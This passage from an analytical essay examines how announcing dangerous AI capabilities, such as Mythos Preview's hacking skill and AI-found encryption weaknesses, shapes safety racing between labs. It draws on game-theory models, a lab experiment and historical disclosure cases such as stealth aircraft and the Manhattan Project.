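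If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a laboratory 23 days behind the leader would have a time horizon about a tenth shorter. The institute could not have detected a difference that small. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time and the sixth after the institute lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. A laboratory six months behind on the same curve would handle tasks about two-fifths as long, and it would reach the leader's present level in six months even if it heard nothing about the leader's progress.

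Both models were well above the earlier trend, and the institute does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-time jump. Others doubt that the jump was as large as it looked. The two competitors rose above the trend within weeks of each other, too close together for one to have copied the other, since any gains Mythos caused in GPT-5.5 should have appeared only after enough time to train a model. The most likely explanation is a shared cause, such as larger training runs or research ideas that both companies had.

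The encryption findings also support this conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they found the weaknesses separately, and neither had published anything the other could have learned from. The evidence would be stronger if they had given dates. Their account rules out joint work, but a rumour from one company could still have encouraged the other to look. The companies also have an interest in the conclusion. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is convenient for laboratories whose research the government wants to slow. Still, one would expect the same view if two laboratories really had found the weaknesses at about the same time.

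Independent discovery also makes an announcement more informative. Suppose a third laboratory thinks the weaknesses are equally likely to be hard to find, so that a comparable laboratory has a 5% chance of finding them in a given period, or ripe for discovery, so that the chance is 50%. When it hears that one laboratory has succeeded, and before it draws any conclusion about difficulty, it puts its own chance at 27.5%. If it then learns that a second laboratory tried over the same period and also succeeded, "ripe" becomes ten times as likely as "hard", and its own chance rises to about 46%. By announcing their findings together, OpenAI and Anthropic showed others that the weaknesses exist and that at least two groups had been able to find them. In the model, the joint announcement raises s as well as f.

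The calculation probably overstates the case, for two reasons. The companies might have said nothing if only one of them had succeeded, so the public was more likely to hear about a double discovery than a single one. OpenAI and Anthropic also resemble each other more than either resembles a laboratory with weaker models, so their success is a less reliable guide to whether such a laboratory would succeed.

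Disclosure should then matter most to a capable organisation that was not already looking, and in cryptography, doubt may have little to do with why it was not. The successful attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. If the prize were worth $50 million, a laboratory with a suitable model would need only a one in 500 chance of success to justify the expense. Failed attempts would add to the bill, and the model itself costs vastly more, but a laboratory that already has one has paid for it. Even a strong sceptic ought to try at those odds. A laboratory that has not tried probably lacks a good enough model or has never thought of using one to attack encryption. News of the December findings is enough to give it the idea, though not the model.

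## How knowing a rival's position changes speed and caution

Developers already in a field also learn from an announcement how they compare with their rivals. OpenAI had a similar model nearly ready when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it learned little about what was possible but did learn how close its main competitor was. A developer that knows this might speed up, slow down, or change how much testing it does before release.

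Economists and political scientists have modelled competitors as trading off safety against the chance of winning. The models disagree about whether competitors behave more safely when they know each other's positions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how close the competitors are, how much a small lead is worth, and whether competitors can respond to each other.

### Trading safety for the chance of winning

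*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's AI-building ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

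A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. With two teams, the answer depends on what they know:

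- **Unknown.** Neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Both choose a safety of µ/(2e), or 1 if that is smaller.
- **Private.** Each team knows only its own ability, x, and chooses a safety of x/(1 + e), again up to 1. Weak teams cut corners and strong teams can afford to be careful.
- **Public.** Both teams know both abilities. The stronger team wins, with a safety equal to its lead divided by e, up to 1.

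The public result follows from the weaker team's options. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety t. To match the leader's score, the weaker team must cut its own safety to t − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning is then also t − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)t. The two payoffs are equal when t = Δ/e. The leader chooses this level of safety because its rival would gain by undercutting a higher one, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit to the leader.

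With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when abilities are unknown, 33% when they are private and 42% when they are public. Private abilities are safer than public ones here because only weak teams gamble when abilities are private, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When abilities are public, even two very strong teams will gamble if they are close in ability. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µ², but the chance that they are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and his co-authors present the added risk from making abilities public as an information hazard.

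The effect depends on the enmity, however. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when abilities are private and 42% when they are public. The unknown case also has limited relevance to 2026. "Racing to the Precipice" likened it to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A laboratory that has tested a powerful model knows a good deal about its own ability, so a disclosure moves competitors from something like the private case towards the public one.

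### A wide gap and a narrow gap

Whether making abilities public helps depends on the gap it reveals. Suppose two developers have an enmity of 0.5 and the stronger one has an ability of 0.9. If abilities are private, the stronger developer chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, whatever its rival's ability, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If abilities are public, its safety level is twice its lead.

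| Rival's ability | Leader's lead | Risk of disaster, abilities private | Risk of disaster, abilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

When the gap is narrow, the disclosure lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.2 and its rival's from 0.3 to 0.1. When the gap is wide, the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.4 to catch up, so it would rather let a perfectly safe leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.5.

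In this example, disclosure makes the race safer if the rival has less than two-thirds of the leader's ability. In general, the break-even point is 1/(1 + e) of the leader's ability, provided neither formula reaches the maximum safety of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), the rival must have less than half the leader's ability. So the greater the enmity between two developers, the larger the gap in ability must be for disclosure to make the race safer.

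Anthropic and OpenAI look like the narrow case, since their test results appeared 23 days apart. A developer many months behind might be in the wide case, but nobody knows how to convert months into this model's units of ability.

A wide gap may also fail to make a very hostile laggard cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up if it is weak or the two sides are only moderately adversarial. But a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, according to a summary of work by Stafford and others in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

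### When luck matters

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model two states competing for a military technology, with a parameter m, called decisiveness, that sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and more than 99% if m is 50.

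This changes what happens when two rivals discover that they are level. Being close is dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the outcome. For two equally able states, the equations give a safety of 2/(m × e), capped at 1. With an enmity (e) of 0.5, both are perfectly safe as long as m is 4 or less. The risk of disaster is 50% at m = 8 and 80% at m = 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one, but whether private or public information is safer depends on decisiveness, m. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close in ability quickly stop cutting corners, because cutting corners gains them little. States that know only their own ability adjust more slowly.

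Public information does not always do much harm in that example. At infinite m, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases. So the example supports the claim that openness helps when luck matters a lot, but it supports secrecy less strongly when luck hardly matters.

Decisiveness is low when researchers must search through many ideas, and high when they know how effort turns into results, as when a new technology is the next version of an old one. Proof that a capability exists could therefore raise decisiveness as well as reveal the gap between competitors. For example, competitors who know that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements may expect further general improvements to increase that skill.

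The early history of the atomic bomb may show a similar change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of US output by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which the team had shown was improbable. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the hurry without any change in decisiveness.

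The paper also gives one historical case for each combination of gap and information. The Space Race is its example of a narrow gap made public. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, is its example of a narrow gap kept private. Because each combination has only one hand-picked case, the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

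### Responding to a rival

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., competitors choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, because a firm at that limit can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

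Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting to stop until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops first. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a type that never stops, they race until the disaster happens.

In September the same economists published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whose model is closer to the situation of AI laboratories. Firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

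The outcome depends on how the effective rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1. If the rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, and both firms prefer the safe one. Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium when strategies depend only on the firms' current positions.

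Now suppose that a firm's newest model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed lag before it is deployed. A firm that abandons the safe pace can then race unnoticed during the lag and keep the lead it has built. Suppose also that the disaster rate is a constant 0.8 above the safe level and firms discount the future at a rate of 3. Keeping to the safe pace is then worth 0.400 to each firm, while racing is worth 0.357 if the rival notices at once and 0.435 if it never does. The two firms can sustain the safe pace only if the lag is shorter than about 0.35, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

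In that model, firms reveal a system by deploying it, but disclosure and deployment can happen separately, as they did with Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research. This could shorten the lag without giving anyone else the dangerous model.

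This differs from the advice of the one-off models, in which developers that are close may be better off not knowing it, because the two kinds of model are about different information. In the 2013 model, teams learn each other's ability, which they can't change, and can respond only by taking more or less risk. In the 2026 models, firms learn what their rival is doing and can slow down on the condition that it does too. In its April announcement, Anthropic told competitors a lot about what its model could do but very little about how fast the company was moving towards the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld even the dates of their encryption findings. Announcements like these show rivals that they are close, but give them little of the information that would help them slow down together.

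### A race in the laboratory

Most of this is theory, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through an online research platform and paired them to play rival companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which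 the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The incentive to be reckless was strong even at 90%. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and could expect 6.8 units each. A player who switched to always choosing Safe against such an opponent would lose the race and get 5.4. If both always chose Safe, each would get 59.

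Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group, 56.4% in the 90% group, and 64.0% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

Players' clearest tendency was to follow their opponents. In one of the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this means choosing it about 70% of the time after an opponent does. The researchers warn that this association may not be causal, since each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the game.

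The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Only one of the four main analyses that include a player's position shows a statistically significant link between being behind and choosing Unsafe, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). That link applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. In the two simpler analyses, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers also found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

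The experiment also doesn't establish whether disclosure is dangerous. Every player could see the opponent's position and previous choice throughout, so there was no comparison group without that information. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. Still, the results suggest that developers may act more recklessly when they see a rival doing so, which is a reason to worry about disclosures that reveal a competitor is neglecting safety.

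### Doubtful assumptions

The one-off models have a single winner, and in their basic form only the winner can cause a disaster. Neither assumption fits the cases of 2026 well. Two companies had models with similar hacking skills within weeks of each other, and two companies found weaknesses in encryption. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter too. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and abilities are unknown, each state chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless the maximum safety level of 1 limits its choice. Safety falls because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

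The prize for being first may also be smaller than it is in the models. If a competitor catches up in 23 days and earns nearly as much, coming second is only slightly worse than coming first, which in these models means low enmity and more caution. The advantage can last longer in codebreaking. An intelligence agency that can read encrypted traffic benefits until the owners replace their encryption, and it can keep what it has already read.

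In the public case, developers also know each other's abilities exactly, whereas real competitors have to rely on boasts, leaks and tests. After the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. There is some reason to doubt this, because by their own figures the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after learning it was ahead.

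The Manhattan Project raises the same doubt. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project kept taking risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then there were other reasons to continue, which a race model with one rival and one prize leaves out.

### Whether it is a race at all

The case against calling AI development a race is that its payoffs may differ from those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does. If the technology is dangerous enough, a developer would rather stop as long as its rival stops too, so the two face a coordination problem. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached this conclusion in 2025, according to a summary in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In their model, mutual restraint becomes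 stable once the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Statements by the companies' leaders fit this view. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Talk of a race may also make cooperation harder, a concern Fernández Domingos and Han draw from earlier research. On this view, an announcement does harm if people treat it as a sign of who is ahead, but could do good if it persuades everyone that the danger is real.

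Tan replies that a large danger doesn't stop a race that is already under way. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% whoever deploys first. Deploying first is worth 10 if there is no disaster, coming second is worth nothing, and a disaster is worth −100 to each side. On average, deploying first is then worth 8 − 20, or −12, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −20. A rational developer therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. A disaster worth −1,000,000 would not change the decision, because the expected harm is the same whichever side deploys. Tan calls the conditions in which developers rationally deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

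The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If nobody deployed when the developer waited, waiting would be worth 0 in this example, and the developer would wait whenever the loss from a disaster exceeded 40. This is also why Fudenberg and Koh get the opposite result, that a high enough danger rules out a full-speed race. In their model the danger comes from the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer, at least until its rival catches up.

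Those who deny that there is a race must therefore show not only that the payoffs favor caution, but also that each developer believes its rivals see the danger and would respond to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when both firms would prefer a safe pace, because a firm that slows down alone ends up worse off. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If real developers risked so little by testing a rival's intentions, one that took the danger seriously would have little excuse for not trying.

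The argument against a race is strongest for dangers that a developer would share, such as losing control of its own AI system. It is weaker for hacking and codebreaking, where a state can benefit from a capability while its adversaries suffer most of the harm. Even there, the state and its adversaries share some interests. A state that finds a weakness in widely used encryption probably relies on the same encryption, and if it learns that two companies have found such a weakness, it has reason to think that others may be able to read its messages too.

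## Whether to conceal, hint or reveal

A government or company that holds a dangerous capability has to decide how much to say about it. An announcement may deter an adversary, win support for the programme and give defenders time to prepare. But adversaries also learn what to defend against, and rivals gain a reason to copy the capability. Saying nothing avoids some of these drawbacks, though outsiders can draw conclusions from silence too.

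### When it pays to reveal

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Green and Long studied this choice for military secrets in long peacetime rivalries such as the Cold War. They concentrate on capabilities that become much less effective once the adversary understands them, usually because they exploit a weakness the adversary could repair. For example, a way of disabling the enemy's missiles electronically may not be useful after the enemy learns about it, whereas a new tank still is.

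A dangerous AI capability can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but announcing it may not help either. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that an adversary will probably disbelieve a bare claim, and that a demonstration good enough to convince the adversary may also show it which weaknesses to fix.

A short formula captures the trade-off. Disclosure is worth b × D − r × L. Here D is the political gain if the adversary believes the claim, and b is the chance that it does. L is the military value that a countermeasure would destroy, and r is the chance that the disclosure leads to one. With invented values of 40 for D and 60 for L, the options might compare like this:

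| Option | b | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim it without proof | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Show the effect but hide the mechanism | 0.7 | 0.2 | 28 − 12 = 16 |
| Demonstrate it openly | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36 − 42 = −6 |

The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends something like the third option, in which a state reveals what its forces can do but keeps the technical data secret. This works only if the adversary can't infer the mechanism from the effect. If seeing the effect were enough for the adversary to find a countermeasure six times in ten, the option's value would fall to −8.

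Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it, which lowers L, and when they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively, which lowers r. Both conditions seem to have held in 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet procedures would have been expensive and unwelcome to a powerful service that disliked change. According to East German intelligence sources, the Americans were also developing a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Washington kept quiet about this programme, which relied on weaknesses the Soviets could have repaired fairly easily.

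The main case study in *Conceal or Reveal?*, American tracking of Soviet submarines, also fits the two conditions, although one case can't establish a general rule. In the 1960s the United States tracked these submarines very well and kept the ability secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

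AI companies weigh disclosure differently because they may want people to develop countermeasures, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. For Anthropic, the main risk of disclosure was that others might build a similar model. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), part of an exchange over Green and Long's article, also discusses the risk of imitation for military secrets. An intelligence agency, however, may lose a source of information each time someone repairs a flaw. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so when it urges everyone to replace their encryption, it may be giving up access it would like to keep.

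### Stealth aircraft, 1980

On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not intercept. According to the Pentagon's transcript of the news conference (1980), the government had kept even the programme's existence secret since 1977. William Perry, the official in charge of research, then said the government would still keep secret the techniques, how well each one worked, the design of particular aircraft, their budgets and their schedules. Brown also would not name the contractors, because the names would help anyone investigating the programme to focus on one or a few planes.

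The two men still revealed a fair amount. They said that stealth combined many techniques, that it involved no new law of physics, that aircraft had to be designed for it from the start, and that several types had already flown. A Soviet engineer could have used each of these facts to narrow the search for an explanation.

Brown said he would have preferred to keep the secret longer, and that press reports had forced him to speak. He later told a congressional inquiry that he had considered saying nothing, discrediting the reports, or confirming that the programme existed while keeping its details secret. He thought reporters would treat "no comment" as confirmation and keep investigating. General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber force, wanted the Pentagon to discredit the story. He warned that giving the Soviets years of notice would be the "death knell" of the system.

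The inquiry sided with Ellis. Its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), concluded that Brown had made the announcement to help the administration in an election year. It also argued that official confirmation was far more useful to the Soviets than rumours, because confirmation helped them decide where to direct their response. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, agrees that politics played a part, but adds that the first stealth fighter was about two years from deployment and would soon need a budget too large to hide.

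Ellis's prediction was too pessimistic. In 1985 American intelligence judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade, because Soviet sensors were limited and Soviet weapons development was slow. Green and Long report that as late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The F-117 stealth fighter performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, and no enemy shot one down until 1999.

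This doesn't prove that the announcement was harmless. The Soviets might have been even slower to respond without it, and they later raised their air-defence budget by 8% a year, though Mahnken links that increase to the deployment of the F-117. American officials might have welcomed the spending, since it left less for offensive weapons. The case supports Green and Long's point about responsiveness. The Soviet Union had spent tens of billions of dollars on defences built around radar and could not quickly replace them. The Americans also had unusually good information about Soviet progress, because a Soviet radar designer, Adolf Tolkachev, spied for them from 1977 to 1985.

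### What silence gives away

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov was trying to persuade his colleagues to resume research on nuclear fission, which they had dropped for war work. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. He had already sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

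The missing papers could have had an innocent explanation, since Soviet physicists had also stopped work on fission and had no bomb project. Suppose Flerov initially thought there was a 20% chance of an American project. If there was a 90% chance that papers would stop appearing with a project, and a 30% chance that they would stop because of ordinary war work without one, their absence should have raised his estimate to about 43%. The same gap would have been much stronger evidence in peacetime, when journals would rarely stop publishing on a major subject without a special reason. If the chance of an innocent gap were only 5%, his estimate should have risen to about 82%.

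The censorship itself was fairly public. During the war TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of journals, that cyclotron research at the University of California had become secret, and that *The Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice for lack of publishable work. The restrictions outlasted the war. APS News (2024) describes a statement sent to *The Physical Review* in April 1946, saying that the army wanted to relax them where it safely could.

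It is doubtful whether Flerov's letter changed Soviet policy. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books points out that Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British government report saying that a bomb was feasible, as well as information about German research. Before restarting the work, Stalin's government consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence. Although the episode is good evidence that an expert can detect a secret from missing publications, it is weak evidence that such a discovery can change a government's policy.

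Silence is most informative where people normally publish. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so one more missing paper reveals little. A laboratory that had regularly published its cryptography results would reveal more if it suddenly stopped.

### Choosing what to leave out

If the holder of a dangerous capability can't stay completely silent, it can try to release a harmless part of the truth. The US government did this within days of bombing Nagasaki, when it published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Leslie Groves, the project's director, thought foreign scientists could easily work out the general picture from newspapers, so he let Smyth explain roughly which methods of producing bomb material had worked but withheld the details.

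Some critics at the time thought he had this backwards, because a country starting its own project would discover the details as it went along but could save years by knowing which approaches to take. Soviet scientists used the Smyth Report to choose between methods, but they also had secret information from Klaus Fuchs, so the report's own contribution is hard to estimate.

The government also tried to take one detail back. The report's first edition said that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. (Some fission products absorb neutrons, which can stop the chain reaction.) The edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945 left this sentence out. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish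 noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail. The deletion signaled to anyone who compared the two editions that the sentence was important.

In December 2026 the public learned about the encryption weaknesses in a similar way, by comparing several partial statements. On 2 December the NSA said the new threat existed "alongside" the known concerns about quantum computing. A US official then said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. This confirmed what some cryptographers had already inferred from the NSA's alarm. Other experts took the warning to mean that AI was adding to the risk that quantum computers already posed to older methods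 such as 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography.

The NSA also revealed information by telling operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to its recommended post-quantum standards. That advice would make little sense if the agency thought those standards had the same problem. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare confirmed that he had been briefed and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the standards, according to The Straits Times. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the standards were unaffected. They also confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries, which the official had declined to attribute to any company.

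The NSA first asked for immediate action, then issued a much calmer statement with two other bodies, which made it harder for readers to judge how urgent the problem was. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told the Journal that the first statement was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall, an executive at an encryption company, thought the government was describing the speed of mathematical progress, not saying that anything had been broken. Both statements can be true, since the NSA was worried that someone might steal data now and decrypt it later. But an organisation deciding whether to pay for an upgrade that month could have found support for either choice.

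Some of this leakage was unavoidable. A useful warning has to tell people which systems to leave and which to adopt, and attackers can read it too. A vaguer statement would have helped attackers less, but it would also have given defenders no reason to prefer one kind of encryption to another. The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The remaining restrictions covered the methods and the dates of discovery, which defenders do not need in order to upgrade.

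### Telling a capability from a boast

Outsiders can overestimate or underestimate a capability. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck. American warships had better weapons but looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles in silos inside the hull. Luttwak compared advanced weapons in peacetime to black boxes, since outsiders can't be sure how well they would work in a war.

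The announcement of Mythos Preview raised the same difficulty. Anthropic sells AI models, and a reputation for having one too dangerous to release is good publicity, so outsiders had reason to discount its claims. But withholding the model cost the company sales, and the British government's tests confirmed much of the claimed ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how large the practical gain was in finding them. For comparison, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the tasks a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, seven months of progress would make those tasks almost three times as long.

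Outsiders can measure the ability to exploit flaws more easily than the ability to find them. An attack on a known flaw either works or fails, so a tester can give several models the same flaws and count the successes. A count of newly found flaws is much less informative unless outsiders also know how many of the flaws matter, how much effort went into the search, and whether a cheaper model or a human expert would have found them anyway. In April, nearly all the flaws were also still secret, and outsiders could not judge how serious they were from the hashes Anthropic published.

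Sometimes the holder of a capability can prove it without revealing the method. Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them together, without knowing how Stephen Weis found them. An attack that is still too expensive to run can't be proved this way. The only evidence is the argument that it would work, and publishing that argument reveals the method. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in this position with the encryption weaknesses, since they reportedly had not yet used them to break any encryption. They can let trusted experts examine the argument in private, but everyone else then has to trust the experts, so it matters who vouches for the claim. A technical director at a foreign cybersecurity agency has less to gain from exaggerating an American company's discovery than the company does.

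### Claims that were false

Governments sometimes pretend to have a capability in order to mislead an adversary. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) describes Operation Shocker, in which the FBI and the US Army used Sergeant Joseph Cassidy as a double agent against Soviet military intelligence. In the 1960s Cassidy passed on documents suggesting that the United States had developed a powerful new nerve agent, which American chemists had in fact tried and failed to make. The Army hoped the Soviets would waste money trying to match it.

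The plan depended on the Americans being right that the weapon was unworkable. A rival that believes a false existence proof will think the weapon more feasible, just as it would with a true one, and may then search hard enough to find something the deceiver missed. Wise suggests that the deception may have encouraged the research that produced the Novichok nerve agents in this way, but the evidence is weak. The Soviet Union might have developed Novichok without seeing Cassidy's documents, because it had been working on nerve agents since it captured German chemical plants at the end of the Second World War, and the real American agent VX already gave it a reason to look for stronger ones.

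The deception in American missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984 is better documented, though its effects are also uncertain. In each of the four tests, an interceptor was supposed to hit an incoming warhead. Mahnken reports that the directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three attempts missed by too much for the trick to work. Before the fourth, the directors removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and officials then announced a success.

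Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but it isn't clear that the rigged test added much. The Soviet ambassador whom Mahnken quotes was describing their reaction to President Reagan's statement and to American technology in general. The Pentagon eventually dropped the deception, partly because the Soviets might have doubted genuine American capabilities if they had discovered it. A company that exaggerates a dangerous capability takes a similar risk, since defenders may ignore its next warning.

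There is stronger evidence that states will spend heavily to counter a threat that never arrives. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Both were expensive, and neither was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the Americans used instead. The American plans had been genuine, but the Soviet response would have been just as wasteful if they had been a bluff.

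### Who hears first

Security researchers have a standard way of revealing a dangerous finding gradually, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately, and they agree on a publication date. The maintainer writes a fix and may share it early with other companies that use the same code. The public learns about the flaw once a fix is available or the deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero team, for example, has long given maintainers 90 days. Without a deadline, a maintainer could postpone the fix indefinitely while users remained exposed and unaware.

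Delaying disclosure gives attackers time to find the flaw themselves. Suppose the chance that one does is 5% each month. Over the 135 days that Anthropic allowed for publishing its reports on Mythos Preview's findings, the risk is about 21%. Over three years, which would not be long for replacing encryption across a large organisation, it is about 84%. The monthly risk would probably also rise as more developers obtained capable models.

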